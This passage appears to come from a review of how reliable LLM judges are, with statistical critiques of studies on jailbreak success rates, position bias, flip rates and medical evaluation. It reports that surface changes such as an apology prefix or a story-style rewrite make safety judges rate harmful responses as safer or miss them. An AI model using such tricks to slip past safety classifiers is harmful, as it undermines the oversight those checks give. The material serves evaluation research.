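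These errors can distort comparisons between attacks. Researchers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags at least one response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, measured against the human labels. If a judge flags at least one response for 80 of 100 requests and its precision is 0.25, the corrected success rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

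The correction is useful but rough, because it discounts false alarms without adding back harmful responses that the judge missed. It also needs human labels for each attack and model, since precision varies between them. It can discount too much when a request has several flagged responses. If precision is 0.25 and errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of three flagged responses is harmful. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

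The "coin flip" result applies to an unusually hard set of responses. People labelled only the responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which other judges would probably have handled well. For example, a judge that was right on 900 plain refusals and on half of 100 harder responses would have an overall accuracy of 95%. The study also can't measure recall over all responses, because the annotators never saw the harmful ones that StrongREJECT missed.

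This screening may have exposed errors that the judges share. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless response in the set as harmful. If the other judges erred on harmless responses independently of StrongREJECT, selecting these responses would not have made their task harder.

The study also reports that 1,437 responses (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) harmless. The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. If the counts are right, almost four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms, so correcting for precision is even more important.

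### What panels are still good for

People often try to reduce shared errors by choosing judges from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models and a large set of true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs within a family (8.4%).

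In the formula for joint errors, the term p₁p₂ depends only on the models' error rates. It accounted for about half of the joint errors, which is why the gain was so small. Choosing a model from a different family doesn't reduce that term, and choosing a weaker model increases it. Joint errors also varied between pairs, from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, so it makes more sense to test a particular pair on labelled items than to rely on who developed the models.

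A better argument for panels does not require the judges to be independent. Without reference labels, nobody knows which judge is best, and a panel can do better than a judge picked at random. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, while its members averaged about 67.5%. The best member was right on 71.8% with a ninth of the calls, but identifying it required labels.

Disagreement within a panel can also help identify which items a person should review. The majority verdict of Kohli's nine judges was right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, but only 63.1% of the time when they were divided. Sending every divided verdict to a person would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but that person would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items, so the panel would have reduced human work only modestly.

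Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested whether disagreement between judges signals a wrong verdict, using five benchmarks and panels of 5 to 17 judges. They ranked items by the entropy of the votes, which is one minus the concordance score. A wrong majority verdict ranked as more divided than a right one 52% to 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the benchmark where disagreement worked best, the error rate was 23% for all items and 10% for the half with the least disagreement. On Chatbot Arena, which compares chatbots' answers, the error rate fell only from 34% to 25% for that half.

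Ba and colleagues did somewhat better, with 63% to 79%, by also using the judges' probabilities for each verdict and, where possible, how those probabilities changed when the answers were reordered. The improvement is useful for deciding which items to review first, but many wrong verdicts would still look safe.

Comparing judges' answers cannot reveal an error that they all make. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) illustrates this with four models that searched 15,600 company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. The models were extracting information, not judging it, but the same problem applies to judges. All four read the same selected passages under the same rules, so they could make the same mistakes. Two other language models then read a sample of the filings in full, and Gun settled disagreements between those two.

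When all four models had found a limit, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 sampled filings. But an estimated 5% of the filings in which all four had found none did contain one. Each of the 16 misses in the main sample came from a shared rule, such as one that left the relevant passage out of the selected text. LLM judges that assess a medical summary from the same partial record could likewise all approve a summary that omits information missing from that record.

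The remedy is to have people review a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the divided ones. If a sample of 60 unanimous verdicts contains no errors, the error rate among all unanimous verdicts is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 verdicts with no errors. In safety work, the sample should cover unanimous "safe" verdicts separately, because agreement may be much more trustworthy for one label than for the other, as it was in Gun's filings.

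### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

If the two premises hold, agreement rates alone can reveal how accurate judges are. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on both labels and errors are independent. For two judges with accuracies a and b, the agreement rate is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, one for each pair, with three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 68% of items, either all three judges are 80% accurate or all three are 20% accurate. The agreement rates fit both solutions equally well, and only the assumption that the judges do better than chance rules out 20%.

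The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, also allows judges to have different error rates for different labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Shared errors make the accuracy estimates too high. Judges like those in the earlier example with easy and hard items would agree on 86% of all items, and the equation would then give an accuracy of 92% instead of the true 80%. For Gun's filings, the Dawid–Skene method put the chance that a unanimous negative was wrong below 0.01%, while the full readings suggested it was 5%.

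*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* instead models the dependence between judges, which can help when some judges share errors that others avoid. It cannot settle every case because, as Gun shows, the votes look the same whether all the judges are right or all make the same error.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any assumption about independence. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. On three datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11% were. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim,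 because their answers are then as consistent as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish these cases from correct answers without further assumptions.

Ranking models requires less information than measuring a judge's accuracy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that a single judge giving pass or fail verdicts can reveal the true order of models if it beats chance and its error rates are the same for every model it grades. Suppose it passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with 70% correct answers then has a pass rate of 72%, and one with 60% has 66%, so the order is right even though the rates are wrong. If the judge instead passes half of the second model's wrong answers, perhaps because they are better written, that model's pass rate rises to 74% and the order reverses.

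With three or more score levels, even constant error rates are not enough. Suppose a judge gives two models the following scores for 100 answers each.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 33 | 30 | 37 | 2.04 |

If the judge is accurate, model B is better. But if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2, and makes no other errors, model A is better, with a true average of 2.20 against 2.14 for model B. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and we could not tell which is right by collecting more answers from the same models.

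Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating a ranking under a range of assumptions about the judges. They did this on five benchmarks, allowing the judges' errors to differ more and more between models. On three, the new rankings stayed close to the original ones, with correlations above 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

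They also calculated a 95% interval for each model's rank, allowing for uncertainty about the judges. These intervals contained the true rank 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 37 to 100% for ordinary intervals, which allow only for the limited number of questions. The weakest result was on Omni-MATH, where the "true" ranks came from an LLM judge that had seen reference solutions.

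## Consistency of a single judge's verdicts

A tester can check a single judge's consistency by submitting the same item again, swapping the order of two answers, rewording or reformatting an answer without changing its content, or rewording the judge's instructions. None of these changes affects which verdict is correct, so a consistent judge should give the same verdict each time.

Two imaginary judges illustrate what these tests can miss. One always picks the first of two answers, and the other labels every response safe.

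| Test | Judge that always picks the first answer | Judge that labels everything safe |
|---|---|---|
| Same item again | Passes | Passes |
| Order of answers swapped | Fails on every pair | Has no order to swap |
| Answer reworded or reformatted | Passes | Passes |
| Instructions reworded | Passes | Passes |

Swapping the order exposes the first judge immediately, but nothing in the table exposes the second. That takes unsafe responses with reference labels.

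### Repeating the same item

Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it judges the same items again. It can be a simple percentage or a chance-corrected coefficient. Norman and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, calculated over three to five runs.

The flip rate measures how often a verdict changes, but papers calculate it differently, so their flip rates are often not comparable. Suppose a judge compares two answers ten times and prefers one in seven runs and the other in three. *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts the share of runs that go against the majority, which is 30%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 21 of 45, or 47%.

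Much of the variation comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from the default of 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, so these rates reflect both chance and sensitivity to order.

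Verdicts still vary somewhat at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word. This is probably because providers process many users' requests together. The mix of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When two verdicts are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model gives. Ayyagari considers this explanation likely but did not test it.

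Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on answers from ten models. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The flips were concentrated in a small share of the items. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on about seven items in eight, but on the rest, around 40% of pairs of runs disagreed.

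A judge's flip rate on one set of comparisons may be a poor guide to its rate on another, although Ayyagari treats the rate as a property of the judge. In his pilot study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9%, over twenty times its rate in the main experiment, on requests from the same benchmark. The pilot compared two Gemini models with each other and extracted the verdict from free text, while the main experiment compared every model with an old version of GPT-4 and forced the verdict into a fixed format. Providers can also make a judge look more stable than it is by storing and reusing its replies. Norman and colleagues disabled this feature, but Ayyagari did not, so his rates may be too low.

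A changed verdict doesn't always indicate a fault in the judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 judges decide which of two responses was safer. At temperature 0, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed on a second run, depending on the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that a change may mean the judge rated the two responses about equally safe. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the share of comparisons that each model won moved by at most 0.6 percentage points.

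Running the judge several times on the same item and taking the majority verdict reduces this noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. The majority can also be wrong, although the study describes verdicts that differ from it as incorrect. If a judge calls an unsafe response safe in 70% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong 92% of the time.

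A repeated run sometimes produces no usable verdict. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) ran judges three times on each of about 3,000 biomedical comparisons and counted unusable replies separately from wrong verdicts. They measure instability as the share of items that a judge gets right at least once minus the share it gets right every time. For a small Llama model, training on biomedical examples reduced instability from 0.08 to 0.05. A judge that gets an item wrong all three times counts as stable on that item, so instability has to be reported alongside accuracy, as it is in their study.

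### Swapping the order of two answers

The position flip rate is the share of answer pairs on which a judge prefers a different answer after the order of the answers is swapped. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour one position. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first answer, with each pair judged in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer has a position bias of 0.5, the maximum.

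A judge can be sensitive to order without favouring either position overall. Suppose it picks whichever answer is shown first on 10 of 100 pairs, picks whichever is shown second on another 10, and is consistent on the rest. Its position flip rate is 20%, but its position bias is 0. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Minimax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its preference on 18% of pairs.

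The order in which a judge sees two responses can decide which model looks safer. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from different models, order shifted the win rate by 29 percentage points with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, which favoured the second response, but hardly at all with Command R. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal this bias, so evaluators usually run both orders and either average the results or treat a changed preference as a tie.

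### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine providers. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences as the reference labels, JudgeBench has 350 in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 in which one answer is known to be preferred. The researchers also ran the consistency tests on 17 of the judges, using only MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The table shows six of these judges.

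| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position flip rate, MT-Bench | Position flip rate, JudgeBench | Kappa with reference labels, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.283 |
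| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.715 |

Test-retest reliability can be a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of all the judges but was among the worst at identifying the correct answer on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 had the lowest reliability but ranked fifth of 21 on JudgeBench.

The study calls it a paradox that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash have reliability above 0.95 but also position bias above 0.10, a level it classes as severe. The published position biases, 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini, look too large for the study's own definition. When a judge prefers the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so only pairs with a changed preference can move the first position's share of wins away from half. Without ties, position bias can therefore be at most half the position flip rate, or about 0.095 for Qwen and 0.061 for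 Gemini. The published figures would fit if they were the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice as large. Frequent ties could also explain them, because ties lower the first position's share even if the judge favours neither position. Either way, the true biases may be below 0.10. The position flip rates are firmer evidence of the problem. Qwen almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, but swapping the order changed its preference on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

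The high reliability figures are also partly due to the settings. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 for all runs, and they cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at that setting but as few as 70% at temperature 1. They also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it. The results may not apply to judges that run at the default temperature or reason before answering.

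The study attributes the gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer and tie), chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which is impossible if the labels are as balanced as the study describes.

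The 34-point gap probably arises partly because raw agreement and kappa cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out those that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, although the study never states this. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 implies agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. About half of the gap would then come from including ties and the other half from correcting for chance. Results on RewardBench, which has no ties among its reference labels, support this explanation. Gemini's raw agreement there was 0.956, which should give a kappa of 0.91 with two balanced labels, and the published kappa was 0.898. The advice to report kappa still stands, but the gap does not measure how much chance inflates agreement.

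Judges' ranks also changed between benchmarks. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places, and Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. That is 15 places, which matches the paper's text but not its abstract, where the maximum is 14. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little, however, because 13 of the judges had kappas between 0.430 and 0.465. JudgeBench separated the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.271 to 0.875, so Llama's low rank there is stronger evidence that it judged correctness poorly than its high rank on MT-Bench is that it judged preferences well.

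Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for testing a judge before use:

1. Report kappa or alpha alongside raw agreement.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, without stored replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

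This would catch both imaginary judges, since a judge that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0 against labels that include unsafe responses. But a judge like Minimax M2.7 would pass the check on position bias despite changing its preference on 18% of pairs, so the protocol should also require the position flip rate. The repeated runs should include some at the temperature the judge will use in practice. The protocol also doesn't test whether verdicts stay the same when an answer's style or the judge's instructions change, which can matter just as much.

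### Changing the style of an answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether superficial features affect which response a judge rates as safer. They added an opening apology, a made-up source or a closing offer of further help to a response, or had a model rewrite it at greater length. The apology was "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and the original response followed in full, even if it was harmful.

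In one test, each judge compared the safety of a response and a copy with an apology added, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the copy safer. Its net preference, the share of wins for the copy minus the share for the original, was 97 percentage points. GPT-4o's was 83 points, while Command R preferred the original by 49 points. Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

This test exaggerates the practical effect, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical responses. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Adding the made-up source lowered it by up to 8 points, and adding length or the closing offer changed it by at most 2. A 15-point increase is still enough to make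 a model look safer merely because it apologizes before complying.

A judge's agreement with human annotators did not predict whether it would resist these effects. Larger models generally agreed with annotators more often than smaller ones from the same family but were not consistently more robust. Combining three judges chosen partly for their opposing biases reduced the effects of apologies and order but did not remove them.

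Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, looked at judges that label single responses as safe or unsafe. They took 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals almost perfectly. The story style had the largest effect on how many unsafe responses the judges missed.

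| Judge | Unsafe responses missed, original | Unsafe responses missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

With only 50 unsafe responses, only the HarmBench classifier's increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories, 7 instead of 11, so the style seems to have made it more lenient in general. Bulleted lists hardly changed any judge's results. These totals may understate how many verdicts changed, since a newly missed response and a newly caught one cancel out. Because all the judges ran at temperature 0, the HarmBench classifier would probably have repeated its verdicts if retested on the same responses, so a retest would not have revealed its weakness on stories.

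*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organization RAND that generates such tests automatically. The tool can add blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase a response, make it longer or shorter, or submit exact duplicates. It can also rewrite a response so that the correct verdict changes. The researchers used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on several benchmarks. The table gives the four judges' average scores on three of them: HarmBench and FORTRESS, which concern harmful requests, and PERSUADE, which has student essays that judges grade from 1 to 6.

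| Change | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | 50 to 62% | 73 to 83% | 35 to 53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable across all the benchmarks, and that formatting generally disrupted the judges more than paraphrasing did, except on FORTRESS. The evidence that formatting was more disruptive is weak. The scores measure how often a verdict matched an expected label rather than the judge's own verdict on the original. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the expected grade on only 38% of unaltered essays, so a score of 35% after a formatting change could occur even if almost no grades changed. The judges' scores were higher on paraphrased essays than on unaltered ones, which is hard to interpret as a test of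 consistency. Each benchmark supplied only 10 to 16 original items, so a single verdict could move a judge's score by several points.

The tool would give clearer results if it compared each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original item. On HarmBench, the drop from 68% for duplicates to 50% for added indentation suggests that formatting matters, but a larger sample is needed to confirm this.

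### Changing the judge's instructions

For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. Zhang asked the judge to assess each claim separately in some versions and to give an overall verdict in others. Some versions described the judge as an experienced safety evaluator. The judge then labelled six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench.

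For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same structure and kind of role changed this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 points. DeepSeek V3 looked the least safe under every version of the instructions, but the models in the middle of the ranking often changed order.

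Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the share labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted work counts as harmful is debatable, so small changes in wording may have led the judge to a stricter or looser reading. Zhang had no reference labels and so could not determine which version was the most accurate. A more precise rule on copyright would probably improve consistency more than averaging over the 12 versions.

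*The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar effect on comparisons of general answers. Two judges each assessed ten questions 20 times under two versions of the instructions, and the majority verdict changed between versions for 5 of the 20 pairs of judge and question. Some of those changes could be due to chance, because the affected questions tended to have unstable verdicts under either version.

A stable verdict can be a fault when new instructions change the meaning of the task. A children's education service and a security research firm may reasonably define safety differently, and a judge should apply the definition it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the new definition differed from the one they already applied. Such a judge could score well on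 consistency tests while applying the wrong definition.

### Why a reliability coefficient can describe the answers instead of the judge

Researchers have also borrowed reliability coefficients from educational testing. One of these, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20, needs only a single run and no reference labels. It applies when a judge checks each answer against a list of yes/no criteria and adds up the points:

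KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

K is the number of criteria, and p is the share of answers that meet a given criterion. The coefficient is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, because the total scores then vary widely.

Suppose a perfect judge checks answers against ten criteria, each of which half the answers meet. The sum of p(1 − p) is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If half the answers meet all ten criteria and the rest meet none, the variance of the totals is 25 and KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 0.1) = 1. If each answer instead meets a random selection of criteria, the variance is about 2.5 and KR-20 is about 0. Only the answers differ between the two cases. A useless judge can also score 1 by tossing a coin for each answer and marking all ten criteria as met or all ten as missed.

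*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the problem using real verdicts. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions from known statements, so the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced usable verdicts for 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the individual criteria. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. The values were this close partly by luck, because the judge's errors were clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. If the errors had been independent, KR-20 for the judge's verdicts would have averaged 0.47.

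In simulations that all had an error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with twice the error rate of another could have almost the same coefficient if the answers it graded varied more in quality. KR-20 has no term for the judge because every verdict comes from the same judge with the same instructions, and nothing in the data separates the judge's errors from differences between the answers.

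Coefficients based on repeated runs measure random variation in the judge, but they too depend on how varied the answers are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 for its two judges' scores, which it describes as poor to moderate reliability. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from noise. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, but the answers were deliberately chosen to be good and averaged above 9. With the same noise, answers whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points would give a correlation of about 0.92.

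To test a judge without reference labels, Zhu recommends keeping the answers and criteria fixed while varying the wording of the instructions, then measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from the wording. This works even for a judge that always repeats its verdicts, although three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. With reference labels, researchers can count the judge's errors directly. Claude Haiku accepted 10.4% of the statements missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Its KR-20 could not have revealed this leniency.

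## Expert judgments as the reference

Zhu built every answer from known statements and could therefore count the judge's errors. Real medical texts have no such answer key. Deciding whether a summary leaves out something important, or whether a reply to a patient is safe, takes clinical judgment, so researchers ask experts for the reference labels. Recall and accuracy then measure agreement with those experts. When the experts disagree, both figures depend on how the researchers combine their opinions into one label.

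Suppose three doctors read 1,000 chatbot responses. All three flag the same 25 as unsafe, exactly two flag another 25, and only one flags another 40. An LLM judge flags 24 responses in the first group, 18 in the second and 8 in the third. Its recall is 0.96 (24 of 25) if a response counts as unsafe only when all three doctors flag it, 0.84 (42 of 50) if a majority is enough, and 0.56 (50 of 90) if one doctor is enough.

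### One expert, any expert, a majority or an adjudicated label

A single expert is the cheapest reference, but every mistake that expert makes counts as an error by the judge. A majority vote among several experts removes some of these mistakes. Some studies instead credit the judge whenever it agrees with at least one expert. The table shows how much this choice matters for yes/no questions that have a right answer, assuming each of three experts is right 80% of the time and everyone's errors are independent.

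| Reference | Perfect judge | Judge as accurate as one expert | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| At least one of three | 99% | 89% | 74% |

A perfect judge agrees with a single expert only 80% of the time. If matching at least one of three experts counts as agreement, a coin toss scores 74%, so a score that seems good may reflect no skill.

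A fourth option is an adjudicated label, which experts settle by discussing the items they disagree on. Unlike a vote, discussion can bring out a fact that most of them missed. But a senior or confident member can sway the rest, and the final label doesn't show how disputed the item was, so a study that adjudicates should also publish the original verdicts.

In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), GPT-4 and four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better summary in each pair or calling a tie. GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert on 83% of the pairs but with the majority on only about 51%. Its agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%.

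All four experts agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs, so on the other 80.8% at least two of the three possible verdicts matched an expert. A judge that picked verdicts at random would therefore have matched at least one expert on at least 60% of the pairs, which makes GPT-4's 83% less impressive. The experts' combined verdict was a tie on 48.5% of the pairs, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have matched it nearly as often as GPT-4, which did so on 51%.

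The study also held out each expert in turn and used the majority of the other three as the reference. The held-out experts matched it 45.1% of the time on average, and GPT-4 matched it 46.95% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is about as consistent with the experts as they are with one another. That is true, but the experts agreed little with one another, with an average kappa between pairs of 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset. This suggests that "which summary is better?" was too vague a question to test any judge with.

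Measured agreement also depends on who the human raters are. On the three simpler datasets, GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority on 51% of the pairs, but with the joint verdicts of two people without medical training on 64%. When GPT-4 and the laypeople sided against the experts, it was often because of fluency or surface detail, whereas the experts put clinical accuracy first. Hiring laypeople to save money would therefore have made the judge look better while testing it less well.

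### What the healthcare studies report

Li and colleagues collected results from 134 healthcare studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 and summarized three measures of agreement between LLM judges and experts.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

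These are good results, but each row draws on fewer than a tenth of the 134 studies. The whole table covers at most 36 of them (27%), since some studies may appear in more than one row. Researchers whose judge did badly may also have been less likely to publish the comparison.

The studies used different references as well. The review mentions the fall from 0.83 to 0.51 in the summarization study as a warning, but 0.51 is below the lowest agreement in the table, so the range either leaves that study out or counts it at 0.83. Similarly, the review reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts, and the range for kappa excludes the lower figure.

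Agreement varies partly because the tasks differ. Agreement was 0.89 when judges checked individual facts in hospital narratives and 0.73 when they rated mental health counselling. The highest figure, 0.96, came from a panel of four models that scored multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines, which is not a reason to expect similar agreement on free-text advice.

Studies can also define "agreement" differently. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which presents a system that writes reports on rare diseases, counted a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. A judge that gave every report an 8 would agree with any clinician who gave a score from 6 to 10. The study also reports a weighted kappa and an intraclass correlation, which would both be low for such a judge, but it calculated them from only 30 pairs of scores.

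### A judge of answers to surgical patients

Some judges do well against a demanding reference. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested one on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four classes, based on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help when necessary. The judge chose the same class as the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852.

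The physicians considered 928 of the assistant's responses correct and 357 incorrect. The judge caught 322 of the incorrect ones, a recall of 0.90, and wrongly rejected 50 of the correct ones. The paper calls the 0.90 specificity because it treats correct responses as the positive cases. The judge's accuracy was 93.4%. Calling every response correct would have given 72%, so the high share of correct responses explains little of the judge's success.

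The researchers were also careful to refine the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions and freeze them before the real test. The judge received approved clinical guidance to check the answers against, which probably helped a great deal.

There are still reasons for caution. The judge and the assistant were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share gaps in knowledge, although the judge flagged most of the assistant's errors. Patients contributed more than 11 exchanges each on average, but the confidence intervals treat the exchanges as independent and so are probably too narrow. "Incorrect" covers everything from an incomplete answer to a failure to send a patient to emergency care, so the overall recall of 0.90 may not hold for the most dangerous responses.

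*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows why it is useful to break agreement down by reference label. Its developers tested five candidate judges against 6,853 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so a judge that always returned yes would agree with them 77% of the time. The largest open models came close to doing this, with nearly perfect agreement on criteria that the physicians considered met and poor agreement on the rest. GPT-5 had the opposite bias and returned yes almost 19 percentage points less often than the physicians. The developers chose gpt-oss-120b, which was slightly strict, and disclosed the direction of its bias.

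### A jury and a second human panel

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared a jury of LLM judges with a second human panel. Pairs of specialists diagnosed 300 cases from a large public hospital in South Africa and scored one AI model's diagnosis of each case from 1 to 5. The jury, three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the same 300 outputs, and the second human panel rescored 30 of them. Both the jury and the second panel saw the specialists' diagnosis and the AI model's output but not the patient's record, so they worked under similar conditions.

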